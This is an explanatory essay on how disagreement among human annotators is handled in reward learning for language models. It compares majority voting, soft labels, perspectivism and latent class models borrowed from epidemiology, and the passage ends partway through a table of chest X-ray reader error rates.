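# Annotator disagreement as information: latent class models, soft labels and perspectivism against majority voting in reward learning

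## Learning from people who disagree

Developers train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly on human judgement. They show people, called annotators, a prompt and two responses, and ask which response is better. Few of these questions have an established correct answer, and annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives many examples. In one, the prompt is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose that four annotators compare the two, and three prefer the short response and one prefers the long one.

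When three of four annotators prefer the shorter of two responses and the fourth prefers the longer, a developer can handle the vote in four ways. Under majority voting, the developer records the shorter response as better and drops the dissenting vote. With a latent class model, the developer assumes that one response is better and estimates from the whole dataset how often each annotator errs, so a dissenter with an excellent record could outweigh three careless colleagues. Epidemiologists use these models to assess medical tests when they have no test they can trust as the truth. With soft labels, the developer trains on the split itself, 75% for the shorter response and 25% for the longer. Under perspectivism, a school of thought in language technology, the developer records who voted for what and trains a model to predict the answers of particular annotators or groups, including the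 dissenter.

### From votes to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues a prompt in whatever way its training data make likely, which can be useless or harmful. The dominant method for changing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators compare or rank outputs. Second, if several people judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements. Third, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the developer discards information when combining the judgements, the later steps cannot use it.

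Annotators can judge only a small sample of prompts and responses, and the reward model has to generalise from that sample to responses nobody has looked at. Since comparisons contain no scores, it also needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

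where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing.

Training adjusts the reward model until it makes the observed choices as probable as possible. It does so by pushing down a loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

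If the reward model scores the short necklace response 1.1 higher than the long one, the loss is 0.29 for a vote for the short response and 1.39 for a vote for the long one. If the developer trains the model on only the majority label, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap in scores widens, so training on this comparison alone would keep widening the gap. With all four votes, or the soft label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where the predicted share of votes for the short response matches the observed share.

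The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true reward, which annotators perceive with random noise, and that they pick whichever response seems better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a common truth. The model also assumes the same amount of noise for every response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that it can therefore express disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. As a result, it can assign the same small gap to two near-identical responses and to two responses that split annotators into firmly opposed camps.

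The scores then steer the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. In the standard formulation, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses $y$ that the policy writes to prompts $x$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the policy for differing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage; the KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions over responses are. Developers often optimize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the policy towards the better-scoring ones in small steps.

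The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For the necklace pair, a reward gap of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the short response by 3 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 243 when $\beta$ is 0.2. Real training moves toward this solution without reaching it. A three-to-one vote can therefore become near-certainty in the model's output, even if the reward model has captured the vote exactly. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward can grow in the same way.

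Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Turning the ideal solution round shows that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward, up to a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, here in the form used by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

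$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The loss still uses the Bradley-Terry model, so the problem of the dissenting vote remains.

In practice, that vote rarely reaches the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the votes to a majority label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets come with either a single annotator per comparison or a single consensus label.

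### Why a vote splits

Some dissenting votes are slips, which the annotator would take back if someone pointed out the mistake. Cao and colleagues mention accidental misclicks, but annotators can also miss something in the response. For example, one prompt in Zhang and colleagues' collection poses a number theory problem, and one response recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not solve the problem. An annotator who prefers that response has probably not noticed that the method doesn't work.

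Other disagreements come from ambiguous prompts. Annotators who would agree under any single reading give different answers because they read the prompt differently. In another prompt, the user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a widely used database program). In one response the model introduces itself in prose as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it prints a command line and waits for input. Which response is better depends on how the user wanted the model to pretend.

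The remaining source of disagreement is a difference in standards. Annotators may read the prompt the same way and make no mistakes, but still judge the responses differently. For example, a prompt might ask for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, with one response saying there are none and the other listing some. Informed, careful people can prefer different responses because they hold different views about animals, or about how far an assistant should go along with its user. These judgements are value-laden, so more care from the annotators will not make them converge.

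Researchers classify the sources of disagreement differently. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people with annotation experience, and identified five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. They stress that problems which look alike in the finished labels often need different remedies. For instance, extra checking catches slips but doesn't fix a badly worded question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a case that is hard to classify, in which the annotator has no preference and picks a response because the task requires one. Such a choice is unstable like a slip, since the same person may well answer differently next week, but the annotator has no considered answer to return to.

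We cannot tell from the votes on a single comparison which of these sources caused the disagreement. If everyone prefers the short necklace response but each annotator picks the other one by mistake one time in four, the chance that exactly three of four votes go to the short response is $4 \times 0.75^3 \times 0.25$, or about 42%. The chance is the same if nobody makes mistakes but a quarter of the population prefers longer answers, or if a quarter of annotators read the prompt as a request for a buying guide. All three explanations give every possible set of votes the same probability, so using a thousand annotators instead of four would give a more precise estimate of the 75% figure but would not help us tell which explanation is right.

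Four votes are not a reliable measure of how a population divides. If the population is evenly split, four annotators drawn at random will still vote three to one half of the time and agree unanimously one time in eight. Unanimity is not conclusive either, because annotators may all misread an instruction in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues point out.

A single vote does not show why an annotator disagreed, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. An annotator who consistently picks the longer response is showing a taste, while one whose dissents follow no pattern is more likely to be careless. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of perspectivist work, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot. Asking the same person the same question twice also helps, as does asking for reasons. All of this requires a record of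 who gave which answer, which a soft label does not contain. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that very different sets of annotations can produce the same distribution of votes, and recommends keeping the individual annotations whenever a developer needs an aggregate.

### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Most experiments on disagreement in reward learning rely on two public datasets that do have several annotators per pair.

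| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 227 | about 1,000 |
| What annotators did | chose between the two responses | rated each response from 1 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

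*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair in MultiPref has four votes, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It puts the number of annotators at 227, while Zhang and colleagues count 189. Annotators could declare a tie or mark a clear or slight preference. After removing overlong texts, Kaufmann and colleagues found that ties made up 26% of the annotations.

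Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities instead of choosing between responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset and describe it in *HelpSteer2*, collected three ratings per response and added two more when the first three were far apart, so the contested responses have the most ratings. Zhang and colleagues derive preferences by subtracting one response's helpfulness rating from the other's, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) introduces a later, separate dataset that contains direct choices between responses.

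Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each answer, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The weighted version suits graded answers because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", neighbouring answers get a weight of 1 and opposite extremes a weight of 16. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. MultiPref's 0.268 means that its annotators' weighted disagreement is 73% of what randomly matched votes would produce. For HelpSteer2 the figure is 61%, so both datasets are closer to chance than to perfect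 agreement.

Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when annotators disagree on which response is better, excluding pairs where no one expressed more than a slight preference. By that definition, MultiPref is more divided than HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2 is more divided if one counts only pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. This may be partly because MultiPref's annotators chose between responses, while HelpSteer2's preferences are differences between ratings.

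These figures describe HelpSteer2 with its disagreements restored. For the released version, Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings in closest agreement and dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Their contractor also removed people who consistently disagreed with others. The filtering removed about half of all annotations and raised weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.791. Filters like these catch careless annotators, but they will also remove conscientious ones with unusual standards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect subjectivity rather than misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to taste and unclear prompts.

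If that is right, the choice among the four treatments matters for a large share of the data, but it is less clear which works best, because that depends on the measure and the kind of judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues test reward models on MultiPref against the majority label, so a model gets no credit for correctly predicting a dissenter's vote. Zhang and colleagues test against every annotator's vote, so a model that picks a single winner can score at most 75% on the necklace pair. A method that recovers the right answer in number theory may have no right answer to recover when people disagree about disciplining a pet.

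## The case for the majority vote

Majority voting has a mathematical argument behind it, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem is about groups that choose between two answers by majority, such as a jury choosing between guilty and innocent, or annotators choosing between two responses. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* needs three premises. One of the two answers is correct, whatever the voters think. Each voter has the same chance $p$ of picking it, and $p$ is above one half. Voters err independently, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters $n$, the chance that the majority is right is then

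$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it rises towards 1 as the group grows.

Suppose that five annotators vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 30.9%, that exactly four are right 36.0%, and that all five are right 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority more reliable, and with eleven it is right 92.2% of the time. The effect reverses when annotators do worse than chance. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and adding annotators lowers that figure further.

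Annotators' votes may not be independent even if they never speak to each other. They read the same instructions and see the same misleading response, and the Encyclopedia points out that such common causes tend to make people err together. Suppose that annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of comparisons, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a fluent response hides a mistake. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority of five is right only 78.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they voted independently with 70% accuracy on every comparison. Larger panels help only slightly. Accuracy peaks at about 80.7% with thirteen annotators, then falls towards 80% because larger panels are more often wrong on the misleading comparisons.

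Real votes can still come close to what Condorcet's arithmetic predicts. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people will agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three will agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the measured 77%. As with the necklace vote, though, sincere differences in taste could produce the same figures.

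The argument for majority voting assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful for value-laden judgements. The Encyclopedia notes that judgements of taste may express desires and have nothing to be correct about. It adds that a standard people construct themselves is enough, provided they settle it before the vote. Annotation guidelines can supply such a standard. If they rank a concise answer above a thorough one, the short necklace response is correct, and the dissenter has misapplied the guidelines.

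*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) instead defines the correct label as the one that most of the whole population of annotators would give. A randomly drawn annotator is then right more than half the time by definition, and random sampling makes the annotators' labels independent. Under this definition, the theorem applies even to the question about disciplining a pet. However, the majority label estimates only the majority opinion in the population from which the developer drew the annotators.

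### When some votes should count for more

Equal votes make sense for equally accurate annotators. For unequal ones, Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, start from a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. Each vote gets the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the annotator's accuracy, and the answer with the larger total wins. The proof assumes that errors are independent, that either answer is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that the accuracies are known. The weights come from Bayes' rule. If an annotator is right 90% of the time, a vote for response A is nine times as likely when A is better as when B is. Independent votes multiply these ratios, and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

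An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If one annotator of the first kind votes for A and three of the second kind vote for B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.22, and the chance that A is correct is 73%. In this group of four, the weighted vote always matches the best annotator's vote, so it is right 90% of the time. A simple majority, with a coin toss for ties, is right 76% of the time. It would take six annotators at 60% to outweigh the one at 90%. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is right 40% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts in favour of B.

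If all annotators are equally accurate and right more than half the time, their votes have equal weight and the optimal rule is a plain majority vote. This also depends on errors being symmetric, meaning that annotators are as likely to miss the better response when it is A as when it is B. Annotators who favour length might choose the longer response 95% of the time when it is better, but the shorter one only 60% of the time when that is better. A vote for the longer response is then weak evidence (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.40), and a vote for the shorter one is strong evidence (0.60 to 0.05). If the longer response wins by three votes to two, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the shorter one is better. Shuffling the order of the responses corrects a bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards length.

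Lopsided errors are common in other kinds of annotation. In *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021) found that crowdworkers labeling photographs mixed up particular categories instead of erring evenly across all of them. Simulations that assumed even errors underestimated the cost of annotation.

### Why developers keep to the simple rule

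The weights are optimal only when the annotators' accuracies are known, and developers have to estimate those. Berend and Kontorovich consider the easy case, in which each annotator has already answered some questions with known answers, and show that even then no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. Short tests give unreliable estimates. On a ten-question test, about 15% of annotators whose true accuracy is 70% will score nine or ten. A score of nine gives them a weight of 2.20 instead of the correct 0.85, and a score of ten gives them an infinite weight. Estimating accuracy without known answers, as epidemiologists do, requires further assumptions.

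Majority voting has no parameters to estimate, so it needs no training data. Liu and Wang (2019) show in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* that it has the same form as the Dawid-Skene model, the standard latent class model for annotators. Both score each possible answer by summing over the votes, and choose the answer with the highest score. The Dawid-Skene model has to learn from earlier annotations how much each vote should add, while majority voting adds one per vote. Majority voting also works on datasets that do not record who voted, and anyone with the five votes can check the label by counting. A label from a latent class model is harder to audit because it also depends on the annotators' votes on other comparisons. If new data lower the estimate of an annotator's accuracy, labels on comparisons they judged months ago can change.

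Counting every annotator equally also satisfies what social choice theorists call anonymity, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists among the most basic requirements on a voting rule. Anonymity matters most if votes are a source of legitimacy as well as evidence.

Weighting votes may not help much when each item has only a few. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, report that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per example, and that practitioners do not find the small gains over majority voting compelling. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) reports a simulation with ten fairly accurate labelers and five labels per item, in which the error rate was 0.86% for a plain majority and 0.83% for a weighted one. Weighting would help more in a crowd with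 a few experts and many guessers.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) argue in *How many labelers do you have?* that majority labels are robust to a wrong model of the annotators. They compare a linear classifier trained on every vote with one trained on majority labels. In the simplest case, they model the chance of each vote as a logistic function of a score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If that model is correct, training on every vote is more efficient. Halving the variance of the estimated direction then takes twice as many votes per item, compared with four times as many for majority labels. But if annotators follow some other curve, or each follows a different one, extra votes per item eventually stop helping the classifier trained on every vote, while the one trained on majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. A majority label depends mainly on which side of one half the vote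 probability falls, so the exact shape of the curve matters less.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which effect is stronger in practice. On two real datasets and a partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues got lower error and better-calibrated probabilities by training on every vote rather than only the majority label. *Quantity vs Quality* (2022) reports the opposite. Two neural networks received the same noisy labels, one as separate examples and the other after a majority vote. The network trained on majority labels did better at every noise level and number of votes tested.

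### More votes or more comparisons

Five votes on one comparison cost about as much as one vote on each of five comparisons. OpenAI's researchers knew that three votes gave better labels than one, but they usually collected only one per comparison so that they could label more comparisons.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, for test data, a labelling budget is better spent on single labels for more items than on majority votes for fewer. Their theorem is about finding the more accurate of two binary classifiers, and a reward model that picks the better of two responses is a binary classifier. If labels are right with probability $q$, label noise multiplies the measured difference in accuracy between two models by $2q-1$. This factor is 0.40 for single votes at 70% accuracy and 0.67 for majorities of five, so voting makes the measured difference 1.7 times as large. Spending the same money on five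 times as many comparisons cuts the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, which helps more. The theorem holds for large enough budgets, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception among small ones. The result can fail if new items are expensive, or if the annotators' errors favour the worse model, as they might if annotators and that model both tended to choose long responses.

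The evidence on training data is more mixed. Khetan and colleagues prove that their method learns better from many examples labelled once than from fewer examples labelled repeatedly, provided that annotators are accurate enough. Dorner and Hardt cite experiments with decision trees in which repeated labels worked better when the labels were very noisy. They also cite later experiments on fine-tuning language models, in which more examples worked better under realistic noise. The later experiments are closer to reward learning, since reward models are usually fine-tuned language models.

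However, more data does not make up for bad data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Human annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated the rest. The project shows the value of filtering, but it did not test whether repeated votes are a good way to filter. A developer planning a new dataset therefore has a good reason not to collect several votes per comparison. The case for the majority label is stronger when the votes already exist or when suitable prompts are scarce.

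### What the majority label discards

A vote of three to two and a vote of five to zero produce the same training target. This wastes information even if every comparison has a correct answer. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a five-to-zero label is right 98.6% of the time. A three-to-two label is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single vote, because two votes on each side cancel out.

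Majority labels also make a reward model overconfident about how people will vote. Suppose 75% of people prefer the shorter response in each of a large set of similar comparisons. The majority vote of five annotators will favour it 90% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on those labels learns a reward gap of 2.2 instead of 1.1. In the setting that Cheng and colleagues analyse, this inflation grows with the square root of the number of votes.

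Under majority voting, minorities can decide a smaller share of labels than their share of the annotators. Suppose that 20% of annotators always disagree with everyone else about a certain kind of request. They will be the majority in only 5.8% of random panels of five. If the developer balances the panels so that each has exactly one such annotator, the minority loses every vote, and the final labels are the same as if the developer had excluded them. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of proportionality under which a group's share of influence over decisions should be at least its share of stakeholders. Majority voting on one comparison at a time can violate this standard without anyone noticing, since no single label looks unfair.

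Scoring a model against majority labels hides the people who disagree with the majority. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that majority panels give a biased estimate of how useful a classifier is to individual raters, and recommends scoring against one rater at a time. For example, if 60% of people prefer a response, a model that picks it will match 68% of five-person majorities but only 60% of individuals.

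Defenders of the majority vote can argue that a deployed model often needs one rule. If a user asks how to physically discipline a pet, the model must either list some methods or decline. Bachmann and colleagues accept that elaborate collective decisions are usually infeasible while a model is running, so developers have to condense people's views into general principles beforehand. If the model must treat everyone alike, following the majority also satisfies the most people. If 60% of users prefer one of two responses and 40% prefer the other, always giving the majority's choice satisfies 60% of users, while giving each response in proportion to its support satisfies only 52% on average.

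This reply assumes that everyone's preference is equally strong. If 60% of users slightly prefer one response and the other 40% find it seriously harmful, most of us would not want the majority to decide. A majority label leaves out the strength of preferences even where annotators recorded it, as they did in MultiPref. Even if the model needs one rule, the developer doesn't have to apply it to the training labels. A reward model that gives a response a 60% chance of being preferred already ranks it first, so the developer can train on the split and still follow the majority when the model has to answer.

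## How epidemiologists estimate test accuracy without a reference standard

Epidemiologists often have to estimate the accuracy of medical tests without knowing the true diagnoses, just as developers have to estimate the accuracy of annotators without knowing the correct labels. The direct way to assess a new test is to compare its results with a reference standard, a measurement that doctors accept as the truth. Sometimes no such measurement exists, or it is too expensive or risky to use on every patient. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) cites a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined reference standard.

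The unknowns are the prevalence of the disease, which is the share of patients who have it, and the accuracy of each test, which is measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that the test is positive in a patient who has the disease, and specificity is the chance that it is negative in a patient who does not.

Researchers who treat an imperfect test as the truth will misjudge the tests they compare with it. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with 1,000 infected and 1,000 uninfected people. The established test detects only 60% of infections but never gives a false alarm, and the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. When the new test is measured against the established one, its specificity appears to be only 69%, because the new test detects most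 of the 400 infections that the established test missed, and these correct results count as false alarms. Prevalence appears to be 30% instead of 50%.

Measuring agreement between the tests doesn't solve the problem either because, as Walter and Irwig point out, kappa depends on prevalence as well as accuracy. Two tests that each have 90% sensitivity and specificity, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of patients whatever the prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 if half the patients are ill and 0.25 if 5% are.

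A latent class model treats each patient's true disease status as unknown and every test as fallible, and estimates the accuracy of all the tests together from the pattern of results. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the tests can agree more often than chance only because they all respond to the disease, so strong agreement means that they detect it well. With only two tests, researchers cannot tell how accurate each one is, but adding a third can make this possible.

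### Facts and unknowns

Let $p$ be the prevalence, and let $\mathrm{Se}_k$ and $\mathrm{Sp}_k$ be the sensitivity and specificity of test $k$. Write $y_k = 1$ if test $k$ is positive and $y_k = 0$ if it is negative. The chance that a patient produces a particular set of results on $K$ tests is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_K) = p\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{Se}_k^{\,y_k}(1-\mathrm{Se}_k)^{1-y_k} + (1-p)\prod_{k=1}^{K} (1-\mathrm{Sp}_k)^{y_k}\,\mathrm{Sp}_k^{\,1-y_k}$$

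The first term is the chance that the patient is ill and gets these results, and the second is the chance that the patient is healthy and gets them. The likelihood is the product of this expression over all patients, and researchers look for the values of $p$, $\mathrm{Se}_k$ and $\mathrm{Sp}_k$ that maximize it.

The products inside each term are valid only under conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a patient is ill, one test's result does not help us predict another's. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, consider this assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though it often fails for tests that measure the same thing.

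Whether the data can determine all the unknowns depends first on how many there are. Each test has an unknown sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence is also unknown, so $K$ tests give $2K+1$ unknowns. The data are the shares of patients with each of the $2^K$ possible combinations of results. Because these shares add up to one, only $2^K-1$ of them are independent.

| Tests per patient | Facts | Unknowns |
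|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

With two tests in one population, very different explanations can fit the data equally well. Suppose both tests are positive in 34% of patients, both are negative in 34%, and each is positive alone in 16%. If half the patients are ill, exactly these results could come from two tests that are each right 80% of the time, from one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time, or from a perfect test and one that is right 68% of the time. The model is not identifiable, which means that testing more patients would not distinguish these explanations.

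Researchers who have only two tests and one population therefore need to fix two of the unknown values in advance. They often assume that the sensitivity and specificity of the established test are known. Walter and Irwig also describe a study of breast cancer screening by mammography and physical examination, which assumed that neither method gives false positives. Either assumption leaves three unknowns to estimate from the three facts in the data, but the estimates depend on the assumption being correct.

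### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter found a way to assess two tests without knowing anything about either in advance. They apply both tests to samples from two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three facts, making six. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four for the tests and two for the prevalences. The design requires three assumptions:

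- The tests' errors are conditionally independent.
- Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
- The prevalences differ. If they are the same, the second population only repeats the facts from the first.

To see how the design works, it helps to combine a test's sensitivity and specificity into one number:

$$d_k = \mathrm{Se}_k + \mathrm{Sp}_k - 1$$

This is how much more often the test is positive in ill patients than in healthy ones. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. Compared with the average for all patients, ill patients test positive more often by $(1-p)d_k$, and healthy patients less often by $p\,d_k$. The covariance of two tests is the share of patients positive on both, minus the share we would expect if the results were unrelated. Under conditional independence it equals

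$$c_{ij} = p(1-p)^2 d_i d_j + (1-p)p^2 d_i d_j = p(1-p)\,d_i d_j$$

In the Hui-Walter design, the share of positive results on test $k$ is $(p_2-p_1)d_k$ higher in a population with prevalence $p_2$ than in one with prevalence $p_1$. Multiplying the increases for the two tests gives $(p_2-p_1)^2 d_1 d_2$. Dividing each population's covariance by this product cancels the accuracies and leaves $p_1(1-p_1)/(p_2-p_1)^2$ for one population and $p_2(1-p_2)/(p_2-p_1)^2$ for the other. This gives two equations for the two prevalences, from which the accuracies follow.

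Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. The Mantoux test was positive for 3.2% of the school district group and 69.4% of the sanatorium group, and the Tine test for 4.1% and 69.9%. Dividing the covariances gives 0.055 for the school district and 0.426 for the sanatorium. If prevalence was higher at the sanatorium, the only values that fit are 2.7% for the school district and 71.7% for the sanatorium. The Mantoux test's $d$ is then $0.662/0.690$, or 0.96. Hui and Walter estimate a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for the Mantoux test, and 96.9% and 98.4% for the Tine test.

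They checked these figures against 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had proven by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients, compared with the model's estimate of 3.4%, and the Tine test had missed 3.3%, compared with 3.1%. The agreement is good, but the check covers only the sensitivities, and the patients came from the same sanatorium report as the second population. The example was also easy, because tuberculosis was so rare in one population and so common in the other that Hui and Walter got nearly the same error rates for the Tine test by treating the Mantoux test as perfect. Their method is more useful when prevalences are less extreme, but it then depends more on its assumptions. The two tests' errors may well be related, since both tests look for a reaction in the skin.

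### Three tests in one population

With three tests, one population is enough, so there is no need to assume that each test is equally accurate in different populations. The design still assumes conditional independence, and each test must be at least somewhat informative. Hui and Walter wrote that there was no simple formula for the solution with three or more tests. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005 working paper, published in *Biostatistics* in 2007) derives one for three tests.

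The three pairs of tests have covariances $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$. If we multiply the two that involve test 1 and divide by the third, the accuracies of tests 2 and 3 cancel:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = p(1-p)\,d_1^2$$

This would give $d_1$ if we knew the prevalence. To find the prevalence, we need one more fact, the three-way moment. For each patient, subtract the average result on each test from the patient's own result, multiply the three differences, and average the products over all patients. Under conditional independence this comes to

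$$m = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,d_1 d_2 d_3$$

Dividing by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels all three accuracies:

$$V = \frac{m}{\sqrt{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{V}{\sqrt{4+V^2}}\right)$$

For example, suppose the prevalence is 0.3 and the tests have $d$ values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Since $p(1-p)$ is 0.21, the covariances are 0.1008, 0.0672 and 0.0504, and the three-way moment is 0.0161. A researcher who sees only these four figures can calculate that $V$ is 0.873, which gives a prevalence of 0.3. The researcher can then calculate $0.1008 \times 0.0672 / 0.0504 = 0.1344$, divide by 0.21 to get 0.64, and take the square root to get 0.8, which is $d_1$. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two tests.

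The remaining three facts, the shares of patients who test positive on each test, separate sensitivity from specificity. If test 1 is positive in 34% of patients, its sensitivity is $0.34 + 0.7 \times 0.8$, or 90%. Its false positive rate is $0.34 - 0.3 \times 0.8$, or 10%, so its specificity is also 90%.

Pepe and Janes found it intriguing that the estimated prevalence does not depend directly on how often each test is positive, and they had no intuitive explanation for the role of $V$. One explanation is that $V$ equals the skewness of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$. When half the patients are ill, the ill and the healthy are equal in number and $V$ is zero. When the disease is rare, a small group has many positive results and a large group has few, so $V$ is high.

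Walter and Irwig apply the three-test model to three experienced readers of chest X-rays, treating each reader as a test. The readers examined X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and recorded whether each showed thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three found thickening in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. The table compares the latent class estimates with the error rates we get by treating the majority reading as correct.

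| | Latent class model | Majority treated as truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Cases missed by reader 1 | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Cases missed by reader 2 | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| Cases missed by reader 3 | 25.1% | 15.8% |
| False positives, reader 1 | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| False positives, reader 2 | 3.5% | 3.7% |
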